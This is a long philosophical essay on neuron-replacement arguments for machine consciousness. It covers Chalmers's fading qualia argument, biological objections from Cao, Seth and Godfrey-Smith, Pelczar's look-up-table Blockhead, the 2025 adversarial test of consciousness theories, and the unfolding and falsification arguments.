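Tye thinks the patient would stay conscious throughout the swaps. According to Phillips's review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Tye also denies that a body controlled by a billion people with radios would have experiences, and infers that a system's history matters to whether it is conscious, as well as its function. If so, a patient might come through the surgery conscious, while an identical silicon brain built in a factory had no experience. Phillips doubts this inference because Tye never makes clear how closely the people with radios copy a brain. Chalmers could also suppose that every system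 in the series was built in a factory. If the factory-built Robot had no experience, Tye would have to explain what happens to a factory-built Joe.

### Replacing only the visual neurons

So far the order of the swaps has not mattered. Suppose the surgeon replaces all the neurons that process vision before any others. The patient's hearing, thoughts and bodily feelings still depend on neurons. If experience is neural activity, it seems he should have all of your experiences except the visual ones. He would be definitely conscious but completely blind, yet he would still describe the players' bright uniforms. Chalmers's argument would work as well as before.

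To avoid this, Mogensen needs a stronger claim, which he calls *neural holism*. On this view, the activity that encodes a sound or a pain is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern. With the visual chips in place, the brain-wide pattern of signals is unchanged and still includes visual information, so the patient never hears the game without seeing it. If the pattern counts as brain activity, he has your whole experience, including the colours. If it doesn't, he has none of it. If it is unclear whether the pattern counts, it is also unclear whether he has any experience.

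People who go blind after damage to the visual cortex keep their other experiences, but their brains settle into a different overall pattern that lacks visual information. The patient's chips keep supplying that information, so his situation is different, and these cases don't refute the claim above.

If neural holism is true, a patient with no visual neurons could see bright red, as long as enough of the rest of his brain was still neural. A sceptic who accepts this view must therefore admit that chips can play a full part in producing a visual experience, and deny only that they can do so without enough neurons around them. This position is consistent, but it is very different from the simple idea that silicon is the wrong material.

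Some reasons to accept holism have nothing to do with silicon. Holism explains why everything a person experiences at one time seems to belong to a single overall experience, and it fits theories on which consciousness requires broadcasting information across the brain. Chalmers accepts a form of it, with some reservations. Even so, Mogensen called his own reliance on holism the greatest weakness of his reply in a 2024 version of his paper. In the published version, he says Chalmers's defenders can reject holism without begging the question, but he doubts they can do the same with vagueness.

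The main scientific reason to reject holism comes from the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who argues that activity within a small region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If he is right, replacing that region with chips could remove vision and leave the rest of experience unchanged, as Chalmers's argument requires. But activity confined to the back of the brain may never reach the processes people use to report or judge what they see. Lamme's theory therefore suggests that healthy people can have experiences they cannot introspect, which weakens the introspection premise. Mogensen allows that a philosopher might avoid this problem by rejecting holism without accepting a local theory like Lamme's.

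Defenders of the fading qualia argument therefore need a claim about the physical basis of experience before they can insist that Joe's experience would fade. They might argue that separate brain areas produce separate experiences, or that vividness, if it depends on neurons at all, varies smoothly with the amount of neural tissue. Neither claim amounts to organisational invariance. Someone could believe, for instance, that vision depends on one area of the brain and have no opinion about whether chips could do that area's work. But the evidence for such claims has to come from studying conscious brains, because the description of the surgery does not supply it.

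## How much of the brain a duplicate must copy

A surgeon replacing a neuron must decide which of its properties the replacement should copy. A neuron sends electrical signals, but it also releases chemicals, uses energy, contributes to a weak electric field and has a colour. Chalmers requires only that the copy determine the person's dispositions to behave, so it must reproduce the signals but not the colour. He allows that a copy less detailed than neuron by neuron might be enough.

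This standard is surprising because Chalmers doesn't think experience consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways. A copy could reproduce the behaviour and still leave out whatever experience depends on.

### Why behaviour sets the grain

The fading qualia argument indirectly supports the standard. Suppose the surgeon's chips don't reproduce the electric field, but this doesn't change anything the patient does or judges. If her experience depended on the field, it would fade without her noticing, as Joe's does. Someone who accepts the introspection premise must conclude that her experience didn't depend on the field. The same reasoning applies to any other detail the surgeon could omit without changing the patient's judgements.

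Chalmers therefore doesn't have to assume that consciousness depends on behaviour, but his case for how much detail a duplicate must copy depends on the introspection premise. Block thinks Joe's introspection has failed, so he has no reason to accept that a detail doesn't affect experience just because it doesn't affect behaviour.

A cautious proponent could require a duplicate to match the brain molecule by molecule, not just neuron by neuron. Brains that match molecule by molecule also match neuron by neuron, but brains that match only neuron by neuron may contain different molecules. So if matching neurons guarantees the same experiences, matching molecules does too, but the reverse doesn't follow. The finer the required match, the fewer systems count as duplicates, and the fewer cases the principle of organisational invariance covers. The strictest requirement is an exact physical replica.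 Chalmers notes that many people who find a replica without experience conceivable still accept that any actual replica would be conscious.

A coarse copy of the brain may omit something that experience depends on, but a copy detailed enough to omit nothing may be possible only in living tissue. In that case, the principle that a functional duplicate would be conscious would survive the objection, but its proponents could not use it to draw conclusions about silicon systems.

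### Designing the chip

*Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, a post on an online forum, considers what a chip would need in order to replace a neuron. Neurons signal to each other partly with chemicals called neurotransmitters, and where a molecule lands can affect whether the receiving neuron fires, so the chip would need detectors for every kind of neurotransmitter all over its surface. It would have to be no bigger than a neuron and work out the effects fast enough to keep up with its living neighbours. It would also have to release neurotransmitters, perhaps using raw materials recycled from the molecules that arrive. But a chip that carried out these chemical reactions would no longer have to calculate their results. The writer suspects that a designer who continued like this would end up building a neuron, but concedes in a footnote that some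 of the internal chemistry might be open to rearrangement.

This account is about design, and nobody has shown that the designer has no other options. Much of the difficulty also arises only where chips meet neurons. In Chalmers's version, neighbouring chips exchange digital signals, so Robot needs no neurotransmitters, though Joe still needs them wherever a chip meets a neuron. But the surgeon can replace a chemical with a digital signal only if the chemical affected nothing except the neuron on the other side of the connection.

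### Parts that do several jobs

Nitric oxide doesn't meet that condition. It passes straight through cell membranes, so it can affect cells that aren't connected to the neuron that released it. Even a complete wiring diagram of the brain would leave this influence out. The philosopher Rosa Cao uses nitric oxide as one of many examples in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), where she argues that few materials, if any, could do what the brain's materials do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, discussing her argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), says that a silicon replacement would have to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. Dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas.

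Cao's other examples cast doubt on the idea that a neuron is a simple unit with inputs and an output. Sometimes a single branch of a neuron releases neurotransmitter by itself, with little effect on the rest of the cell. A neuron's activity also changes how it will respond later, so a good copy has to change in the same way. Cells called astrocytes, which are not neurons, help regulate the connections between neurons. Researchers have found that astrocytes directly control some fruit fly behaviour, including startle responses.

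Cao attributes this complexity to the brain's evolutionary history. Evolution reuses existing parts, whereas an engineer can give each part one job. For example, ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also carries signals in the brain. Once several processes depend on the same part, a change that suits one may disrupt the others. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this build-up of dependencies *generative entrenchment*. A substitute for ATP would have to work as both a fuel and a signal, and be compatible with everything that relies on either role.

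Laboratory studies support the individual facts, but Cao infers from how numerous and interlocking these jobs are that no non-living material could do them all together. She also points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. This would rule out a molecule-by-molecule simulation that keeps pace with a living brain, at least on any foreseeable hardware. But a chip needs such a simulation only if no simpler rule predicts what the neuron will do.

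The inference also depends on how exact the match has to be. Cao says that even a *green* functional duplicate of a brain is naturally impossible. A brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but probably no collection of green materials could do exactly what the brain's materials do. If "exactly" is this strict, your brain today may not be a duplicate of your brain last week. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, compares the patterns that matter in biology to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air moves through it. Cao agrees that descriptions at this middle level would be useful, but leaves open whether other materials could satisfy any of them. There is some reason to expect that they could, since people stay conscious while their brains change in many small ways, and whatever experience depends on must therefore tolerate a good deal of variation.

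### Metabolism, fields and timing

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith starts from a lower level, the nanometre scale at which cells carry out their chemistry. At that scale, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, with forces much stronger than any that the cell's own parts can exert. The parts work by nudging random movements in useful directions. Godfrey-Smith concludes that familiar machines, with parts that push one another, are a poor model of the physical basis of a mind. He doesn't reject functionalism, but he thinks a functionalist can deny that systems made of very different materials could have minds like ours, because they would not function in the same way.

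As Seth reports the argument, replacing living parts with non-living ones will inevitably change how the brain works internally and how the person behaves. The causes include metabolic limits on neurons, the brain's electromagnetic fields, and the fine timing of its activity. If the person behaves differently, we need not suppose that consciousness survives. In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Godfrey-Smith adds that a living system's activity continually changes the rules the system follows. A chip might match a neuron in any single operation but still come to behave differently as these changes accumulate.

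The physics of the "molecular storm" is not in dispute, but its relevance to experience is an inference. Godfrey-Smith himself says that cells get a consistent result from vast numbers of mostly meaningless changes, so a replacement that produced the same result might be able to leave most of those changes out. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg rejects Godfrey-Smith's argument in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* (2018), saying it fails largely because of the nature of metabolism and the way it divides into modules.

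A difference in behaviour doesn't by itself remove the puzzle about Joe, either. Suppose his chips fire a few thousandths of a second late, so that he hesitates slightly more than you do. He is no longer your functional duplicate, so organisational invariance doesn't apply to him. But the introspection premise covers any rational and attentive conscious being. If Joe's experience has almost gone and he still sincerely describes a vivid basketball game, his mistake is just as strange. Godfrey-Smith needs the differences to be large enough to affect what Joe judges about his experience, or how well he reasons, as drowsiness does.

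### Spikes that might protect the cell

Seth's example from recent neuroscience concerns spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use as signals. Neurons often fire without any input. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis and protect from reactive oxygen species*, propose that these spikes protect the cell by using energy. When a neuron uses little energy, ATP builds up and the machinery that produces it nearly stalls. Electrons then escape from this machinery and form reactive oxygen species, molecules that can damage the cell. A spike uses up ATP, so production speeds up again.

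They explored the idea with a series of computer models. In a simple one, a neuron's readiness to fire depends on a single number:

metabolic signal = ROS × (ATP − ATP₀)

ROS is the level of reactive oxygen species, and ATP₀ is the level of ATP at which the neuron produces the fewest reactive oxygen species. When ATP is plentiful and ROS is high, the signal is large and positive, and if it exceeds a threshold, the neuron fires without any input. When ATP is scarce and ROS is high, the signal is negative, and if it falls below a second threshold, the neuron doesn't fire even if other neurons stimulate it. Between the two thresholds, the neuron responds to its inputs as usual.

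The models show that such a mechanism could work and could produce firing patterns like those of real neurons, but not that neurons use it. Scientists have observed reactive oxygen rising in other kinds of cell when those cells use little energy, but Chintaluri and Vogels say nobody has observed this in neurons. They also list experiments that could prove their theory wrong. Seth therefore goes too far when he describes their study as showing that some spikes have this protective role.

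Even if the theory is right, Seth's conclusion that a neuron's spiking "cannot be decoupled from its metabolic foundations" doesn't follow. The equation suggests how an engineer could separate them. A chip could keep a running estimate of how much ATP and reactive oxygen the original neuron would have contained, and fire whenever that neuron would have fired to protect itself. The chip's spikes would not protect a cell, but Chalmers defines functional organisation by what causes what, not by what anything is for. On his definition, the chip would have to track two more quantities if the theory is right, but it wouldn't have to be alive.

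Energy may still limit what anyone can build. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues in *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* (2022) that defenders of substrate independence overlook unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information. A chip that tracked every relevant molecule might use far more power than a neuron and overheat the brain around it. This is a reason to doubt that Joe could exist, but not to think that experience depends on metabolism.

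### Imagining a duplicate that could not exist

Seth expects defenders of replacement arguments to admit that a silicon brain would be hard to build, but to say that we can just imagine one. He answers that we can't learn much about the actual world by imagining something we have good reason to think the laws of nature forbid.

Physicists can learn how objects move by imagining a frictionless surface, even though no such surface could exist. This works because as the friction on real surfaces decreases, objects on them behave more and more like the imagined case. We have no similar series of real cases for silicon brains. Nobody has replaced a growing share of someone's neurons with better and better chips and tracked the person's experience, and as earlier sections explained, the person's reports could not settle what had happened to that experience.

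Seth's objection is serious for Chalmers, whose conclusion is about what the laws of nature allow. But its strength depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that a silicon duplicate is impossible. Seth says that the biological arguments challenge the assumption that silicon must support consciousness, but do not disprove that it could.

### What the conditional defence costs

The first of Chalmers's two replies to biological objections is to add the missing detail to the copy. He says that if glial cells, the family that includes astrocytes, play a real part in the brain's processing, they belong to its functional organisation and the surgeon must replace them too. An engineer could include nitric oxide too, by dividing the brain into tiny cubes and treating each as a component whose state is its nitric oxide concentration. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation doesn't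 require components to be neurons or influences to travel along wires.

Researchers could in principle find out when to stop adding detail to a duplicate. Seth describes measures of whether a coarse description of a system predicts its future as well as a more detailed one does. Engineers design computers so that it does, which is why a programmer can ignore the voltages in a working machine. Whether the same is true of a brain is an open question. The measures could show which details affect what the brain does next, but not which affect experience.

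The other reply is that organisational invariance is a conditional principle, so it can be true even if no silicon duplicate is possible. Cao agrees that her case is compatible with the principle, because she is asking whether different materials can have the same organisation, not what follows if they do. Block's objection, however, contradicts Chalmers's principle. Pelczar, who defends a much more liberal view than either of them, explains the difference in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Cao thinks that a mind may need biology because only biological material can do the necessary work, whereas Block thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness beyond the work it does.

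This distinction limits what the biological evidence can show. Nitric oxide, astrocytes and protective spikes interest scientists because they affect how neurons fire or how animals behave. Chalmers's standard already requires the surgeon to copy any detail that has such effects, and these studies give no reason to think that a detail without them matters to experience. The evidence therefore supports making the copy more detailed, but it doesn't support Block's further claim. Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* makes a similar distinction between doubts about what computers can do and the view that they would lack consciousness even if they did everything, broadly speaking, that a conscious animal does. Someone who holds the second view has to explain why consciousness requires some low-level process that makes no difference at the broader level.

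So the conditional defence succeeds, but each detail that Chalmers adds to the copy makes the principle harder to use. To conclude from it that a particular machine is conscious, a person needs to believe both that the principle is true at a certain grain and that the machine matches a brain at that grain. Here are some invented probabilities for an ambitious future machine, on the assumption that the two beliefs are independent:

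| What the copy preserves | The principle is true at this grain | The machine matches a brain at this grain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the whole brain | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Signals among neurons | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Chemistry inside neurons | 95% | 1% | 1% |

The last column shows how much the principle supports the claim that the machine is conscious, though the machine might also be conscious without matching a brain. With these figures, someone who answers the critics by moving to a finer grain becomes almost certain of the principle but learns almost nothing from it about the machine. Chalmers wrote in 1995 that his arguments support some of the ambitions of artificial intelligence, and that a duplicate made of water pipes would be conscious. If Cao is right about how much a duplicate must copy, one could not be made of water pipes.

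The principle would still be a useful claim about consciousness. It implies that if an artificial brain is not conscious, the reason is something it fails to do, not the material it is made of. A scientist who accepted this would look for missing functions rather than a special ingredient in neurons.

### A brain made of spreadsheets

Pelczar, by contrast, defends the coarsest grain in the table. He thinks a brain's experiences depend on its *input-output properties*, meaning the states of its sensory and motor neurons and the way the motor neurons respond to what the sensory neurons have received. On his view, the wiring in between makes no difference, provided it produces the right responses. This isn't quite behaviourism, because a paralysed person's motor neurons can respond normally even though the body doesn't move.

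The standard test case is Block's giant look-up table, which philosophers call Blockhead. In Pelczar's version, a computer with a vast workbook of spreadsheets replaces your brain and communicates with your body by radio. Each row of a sheet lists a possible pattern of sensory signals, the signals to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. The computer finds the row that matches the current input, sends the output and changes sheets. Because the open sheet depends on what has happened so far, Blockhead can respond differently to the same question on different days, as a person would.

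The bell device from the first section, which ignores the first signal it gets and responds to every later one, can also run on a workbook:

| Open sheet | Signal now? | Bell at the next step | Sheet to open next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Silent | 1 |
| 1 | Yes | Silent | 2 |
| 2 | No | Silent | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | Silent | 3 |
| 3 | No | Rings | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | Rings | 3 |

If the workbook starts on sheet 1, its bell always rings at the same steps as the original's. But the workbook has only a record of which sheet is open, and nothing in it corresponds to the original's three interacting parts. The two devices are therefore duplicates only in their inputs and outputs.

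Three sheets are enough because most of the device's past doesn't affect what it will do. A person's past matters much more. Even with only two possible inputs and ten arriving each second, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ possible histories after one minute, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Pelczar accepts that a workbook with a sheet for each history could never exist, and says that an artificial neural network with the right inputs and outputs but unfamiliar wiring would be more realistic.

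Most functionalists, including Chalmers, deny that Blockhead has a mind. Pelczar first argues that it has beliefs. He says beliefs are whatever is directly responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of belief, and that the brain's input-output properties are directly responsible for that behaviour. Blockhead shares those properties with you, so he concludes that it shares your beliefs. A critic can reply that beliefs are the inner states that give a brain its input-output properties. Pelczar recognises this reply and tries to show that nobody has a good reason to require any particular inner states.

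One suggested reason for denying that Blockhead has beliefs is that someone wrote down all its possible responses in advance. Pelczar imagines a demon who has written down every possible state of your brain and pushes your brain from each state to the next according to his notes. You would still have beliefs, so advance planning can't be what disqualifies Blockhead. This seems right about planning, but your whole brain would still be in a rich pattern of activity at every moment, while Blockhead has one open spreadsheet. The example doesn't show that this difference is irrelevant to belief.

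Pelczar then adapts the dancing qualia argument. He imagines Blocky, whose brain is exactly like yours except that a workbook does the job of the visual cortex. A switch exchanges Blocky's workbook for your visual cortex, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Flipping the switch doesn't alter the inputs and outputs of Blocky's brain, so it doesn't alter his beliefs. He goes on believing that his visual experience is stable.
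2. A sane and sober person can't be wrong about whether their experience has just changed dramatically.
3. So Blocky's visual experience stays the same.
4. After the flip, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours was, so he has the visual experience that you had.
5. So he already had that experience when the workbook was doing the work.

Pelczar thinks similar arguments apply to the other kinds of experience, and concludes that if Blockhead existed, it would have all the experiences of an ordinary person.

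Pelczar defends the second step by appealing to our confidence that our colours are not dancing now. But in answer to another objection, he explains how introspection could mislead a person about their own beliefs, comparing it to a dashboard temperature gauge that gives false readings if the thermometer comes loose from the engine. A critic of the second step can use the same comparison, because the workbook, like the chips in Schwitzgebel's example, would send the usual signals whether or not Blocky saw red. Pelczar needs to explain why introspection can mislead us in this way about our beliefs but not about our experiences.

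### Whether the switch can select a grain

Chalmers and Pelczar use nearly the same argument at different levels of detail. Each claims that a chosen set of properties determines what a person believes, and uses the switch to conclude that those properties also determine experience.

The two conclusions are compatible because brains with matching neurons also have matching inputs and outputs. If matching inputs and outputs guarantee the same experiences, then matching neurons do too. So if Pelczar is right, Chalmers's principle is true but requires more copying than necessary. The question is how coarse the copy can get before the argument fails, and Chalmers can't easily say that it fails as soon as the surgeon stops copying individual neurons. He said that Searle's silent patient had no room for new beliefs because his remaining neurons were working as usual, and the same is true of Blocky,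 whose neurons outside the visual cortex all do just what yours do. If the switch shows anything about silicon neurons, it seems to show that the internal wiring of the visual cortex doesn't matter either.

Chalmers could accept this, since he allows that a coarser grain might be enough. But the surgeon could then replace other regions with workbooks and combine neighbouring workbooks until a single one controlled the whole body. Chalmers denies that such a system shares your judgements. He must therefore say at which step the judgements stopped, a question very similar to the one he asks sceptics about experience.

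A proponent can refuse to answer Pelczar's question on the grounds that workbooks this large are naturally impossible, so nothing in the actual world would follow from his story. Cao dismisses Blockhead on similar grounds. But a proponent who gives this reply can't also tell Seth that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build Joe. And if Pelczar replaces the workbooks with artificial neural networks small enough to exist, the proponent has to answer the question.

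The person reports no change whether the surgeon has copied every molecule or only the inputs and outputs, so the switch can't show how much of the brain a duplicate must copy. Chalmers and Pelczar each choose a level of detail by relying on a view about which internal structure, if any, a system needs in order to judge that it is seeing red.

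## Whether a theory of consciousness could say what matters

Critics of replacement arguments often say that a surgeon would need a theory of consciousness to know which properties to preserve. Such a theory would list R, the properties that consciousness depends on, and anyone could then compare it with F, the properties that the duplicate shares by stipulation. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 that found more than 200. But these theories disagree about duplicates, and it is doubtful that any experiment could show which is right about them.

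### What the main theories imply

The answers depend on how someone makes the copy. A surgeon could replace each neuron with a chip and wire the chips together as the neurons were. Or an ordinary computer could run a program that calculates what every neuron would do, and send the results to the body. Chalmers's principle covers both, since he accepts that even a homunculus updating written records of each neuron would produce experience.

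Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. Both copies would make the same information available to the same systems, so if broadcasting is all that matters, both would be conscious. In the best-known scientific version, neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting. Someone who treats those neurons as essential to the theory will conclude that a copy without them would not be conscious.

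Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how the parts of a system physically affect one another. Its measure, Φ (phi), is high when the system as a whole constrains its own next state much more than its parts would separately. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch think a computer simulating every neuron and synapse of a brain would experience nothing. Each transistor in a computer depends on only a few others, so the machine would probably divide into many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever program it ran.

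A copy with a chip for each neuron keeps the brain's physical loops, so its Φ could be high. Under the theory, however, a system is not conscious as a whole if it divides into parts with higher Φ. Whether the copy was conscious would therefore depend partly on the wiring inside each chip, which a neuron-level description leaves out.

| Theory | A chip for each neuron | A simulation on an ordinary computer |
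|---|---|---|
| Global workspace, if only broadcasting matters | Conscious | Conscious |
| Integrated information | Possibly conscious, depending on the chips | Not conscious as a whole |
| Views on which living tissue is essential | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Integrated information theory conflicts with organisational invariance, but it gives neurons no special status. An ordinary computer built out of living cells would presumably have as little integrated information as one built out of transistors. Critics therefore can't use the theory to support the claim that biology plays a special role in consciousness.

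### The 2025 test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison of the two theories. Its co-authors include Tononi, Koch, Dehaene and Chalmers. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

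The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few target images. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI in 120 people, with sensors for the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34. All the images were easy to see, so the researchers could compare what people experienced with activity in the areas each theory picks out.

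| What the researchers looked for | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the image | Strongest at the back of the brain | Also in the prefrontal cortex, at the front | Image category in both areas; the direction a face was turned almost only at the back |
| Activity while the image lasts | Sustained at the back | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | Sustained at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back; the predicted pair of bursts at none of 655 at the front |
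| Areas working in step | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | Only brief links at the back; the predicted front-to-back links on one measure but not on the main one |

The researchers could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70 per cent using those at the front. Each theory therefore got something right but failed on a prediction its supporters had agreed was important.

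None of this bears on whether a functional duplicate would be conscious. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested each theory's claims about where in the brain consciousness is located. A theorist could respond to a bad result by changing the location and keeping the core. Even if every prediction of one theory had succeeded, all the data would have come from people, whose brains are made of neurons. Prefrontal bursts that exactly matched the prediction would fit the hypothesis that consciousness is broadcasting and the hypothesis that it is broadcasting *by neurons* equally well.

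*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson of the test is about the measurements. For example, some higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state, share global workspace theory's prediction about the front of the brain, so the same measurement can't distinguish them from it. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a plan to compare the two theories from the test again, this time in mice and non-human primates. The new comparison may narrow down which brain processes matter, but it will again involve only living brains.

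### Assuming an answer in order to use a theory

Researchers who want to apply these theories to machines have to settle in some other way whether material matters. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues openly adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. This is the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They used several neuroscientific theories to list features that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious, but left out integrated information theory because it conflicts with their hypothesis.

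Taking computational functionalism as a working hypothesis is a reasonable way to find out what follows if it is true. But the resulting list is not evidence for the bridge premise, because the working hypothesis already supplies that premise.

Recurrent processing theory shows how much the hypothesis contributes. Victor Lamme, who proposed the theory, thinks an image becomes conscious when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. In a brain, this feedback is both a step in the processing and a physical loop of neurons. A computer can carry out the step without a corresponding physical loop by running the same instructions repeatedly. Usher, Negro and colleagues noted in *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023) that one could read the theory as requiring only the step, as Butlin and Long's group does. But they objected that treating neurons as a mere means of carrying out the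 processing is ad hoc. Lamme's experiments can't show which reading is right, because human brains have both the step and the loop.

### A loop and its unfolded copy

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argue that no experiment could decide such a question. Their argument is against theories that tie consciousness to a certain pattern of physical connections, and it relies on the fact that networks with very different connections can respond identically.

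A pair of small devices illustrates this. One is a loop of two parts, P and Q:

- P is on at the next step if *exactly one* of Q and the incoming signal is on now.
- Q is on at the next step if P is on now.
- A lamp is lit whenever Q is on.

P affects Q and Q affects P, which makes the network *recurrent*. The other device is *feedforward*, meaning that influence runs through it in only one direction:

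- D1 is on at the next step if a signal is coming in now.
- D2 copies D1 one step later, and D3 copies D2 one step after that.
- L is on at the next step if exactly one of D1 and D3 is on now.
- A lamp is lit whenever L is on.

With every part off at the start, and signals at steps 0 and 3, the devices do the following:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
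| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q (lamp of the loop) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L (lamp of the copy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lamps agree up to step 5, as they would for any other series of signals. They differ at step 6 because the first signal is still going round the loop but has left the feedforward device. Two more delay parts, with L adjusted to account for them, would extend the agreement to step 7. An engineer can therefore match the loop for any period fixed in advance, but needs more parts for a longer period.

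According to integrated information theory, the loop has some Φ and the feedforward device has none. The theory's supporters pointed out this kind of consequence themselves. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014) compared a recurrent network with a feedforward one that gave the same outputs over at least four steps, and concluded that only the recurrent one would be conscious.

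Doerig and colleagues imagine the same done to a whole brain. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists study consciousness through people's reports, or through other signs that reliably go with reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs.
3. Only by looking inside could anyone tell two such systems apart.
4. Looking inside doesn't reveal which system is conscious, because the link between inner workings and consciousness is what scientists are trying to discover.
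5. So a theory that ties consciousness to recurrence is false if the feedforward system is conscious, and untestable if it is not.

Critics have questioned the second step. Usher and colleagues point out that a loop can stay active without input, which may matter for dreams. They deny that a feedforward network can fully match this. The paper *Time consciousness* suggests that the dispute comes partly from treating each response as an input at one moment and an output at a later one.

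These objections may save integrated information theory from the unfolding argument, but they don't help anyone test a theory on Chalmers's duplicates. A copy with a chip for each neuron keeps all the brain's loops, so it keeps any activity that continues without input. It also reacts the same way when an experimenter stimulates a single part, provided the chips respond to stimulation as neurons do. The third and fourth steps therefore apply more strongly to it than to an unfolded brain.

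This helps replacement arguments less than their proponents might hope. If Doerig and colleagues are right, the claim that a duplicate lacks experience is outside science because nobody can test it, but it may still be true. The claim that the duplicate has experience is no easier to test.

### Swapping the system and keeping the report

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalized the unfolding argument. They distinguish a theory's *prediction* about an experience from the experimenter's *inference* about it. The prediction comes from data about what is going on inside a system, while the inference usually comes from a report. If the theory predicts from a brain scan that a volunteer is seeing a cat, but she says she is seeing a dog, the mismatch counts against the theory.

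Suppose the prediction and the report agree. The experimenter then replaces the volunteer with a system that gives the same reports but works so differently inside that the theory predicts no experience:

| System | Report | Experimenter's inference | Theory's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | "I see a cat" | Experience of a cat | Experience of a cat |
| Substitute | "I see a cat" | Experience of a cat | No experience |

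The second row is a mismatch, so the theory is false if the inference is correct. Kleiner and Hoel argue that if internal data and reports can vary independently, a substitute like this exists for every theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions. A theorist can avoid the problem by making the predictions depend strictly on reports, but then no mismatch can occur and the theory is unfalsifiable.

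The argument for the first half of the dilemma works only if the experimenter trusts the substitute as much as the volunteer. But the dispute about duplicates is over whether to trust a system with unfamiliar insides. A supporter of the theory can say that the substitute's report is poor evidence, and no experiment could refute this. The supporter then keeps the theory by assuming that the substitute has no experience, just as the experimenter assumed that it does.

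*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the dilemma to functionalist and computational theories, which some researchers had hoped would escape it. The paper argues that a theory is false if it makes different predictions about consciousness for two programs that compute the same function. It calls theories that depend strictly on the experimenter's inferences "trivial". This argument has the same weakness, because it assumes that identical outputs are equally good evidence of experience in both programs.

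### When two systems have the same function

Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that a substitute can differ internally without changing what a functionalist theory predicts. His example is an electronic tollbooth counter that cycles through eight states. Engineers can build it with or without feedback. The two versions represent the eight states with different patterns of on and off, but go through them in the same order. A theory that depends only on these abstract states makes the same prediction about both. Ganesh proves that no substitute that matches all of a system's inputs and outputs can falsify a theory of this kind.

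The proof succeeds because Ganesh defines functional states so that two systems share them whenever they give the same outputs for all possible inputs, however they produce those outputs. On this definition, the three-part bell device described earlier and the three-sheet workbook that imitates it have the same functional organisation, whereas Chalmers's definition distinguishes between them. Ganesh's reply therefore protects a view like Pelczar's, on which only inputs and outputs matter, but Chalmers's finer-grained functionalism still faces the dilemma.

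Usher and colleagues make a similar point about global workspace theory. Michael Herzog, one of the researchers behind the unfolding argument, and his colleagues have replied to critics that a look-up table would also contain a global workspace if the workspace is defined by its function. But searching a table for the right answer is a different procedure from broadcasting information to many systems. If the two count as the same because they lead to the same behaviour, the theory has become a form of behaviourism rather than functionalism in the usual sense.

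Usher and colleagues also think the unfolding argument proves too much. Behaviour doesn't determine a system's wiring, but it doesn't determine which procedure the system uses either. Someone who doubles a number directly gives the same answer as someone who adds seven, subtracts seven and then doubles it. If inputs and outputs were the only evidence, psychologists could never discover how people remember things or make decisions. Since psychologists have made progress on these questions, Usher and colleagues conclude that something in the argument is wrong.

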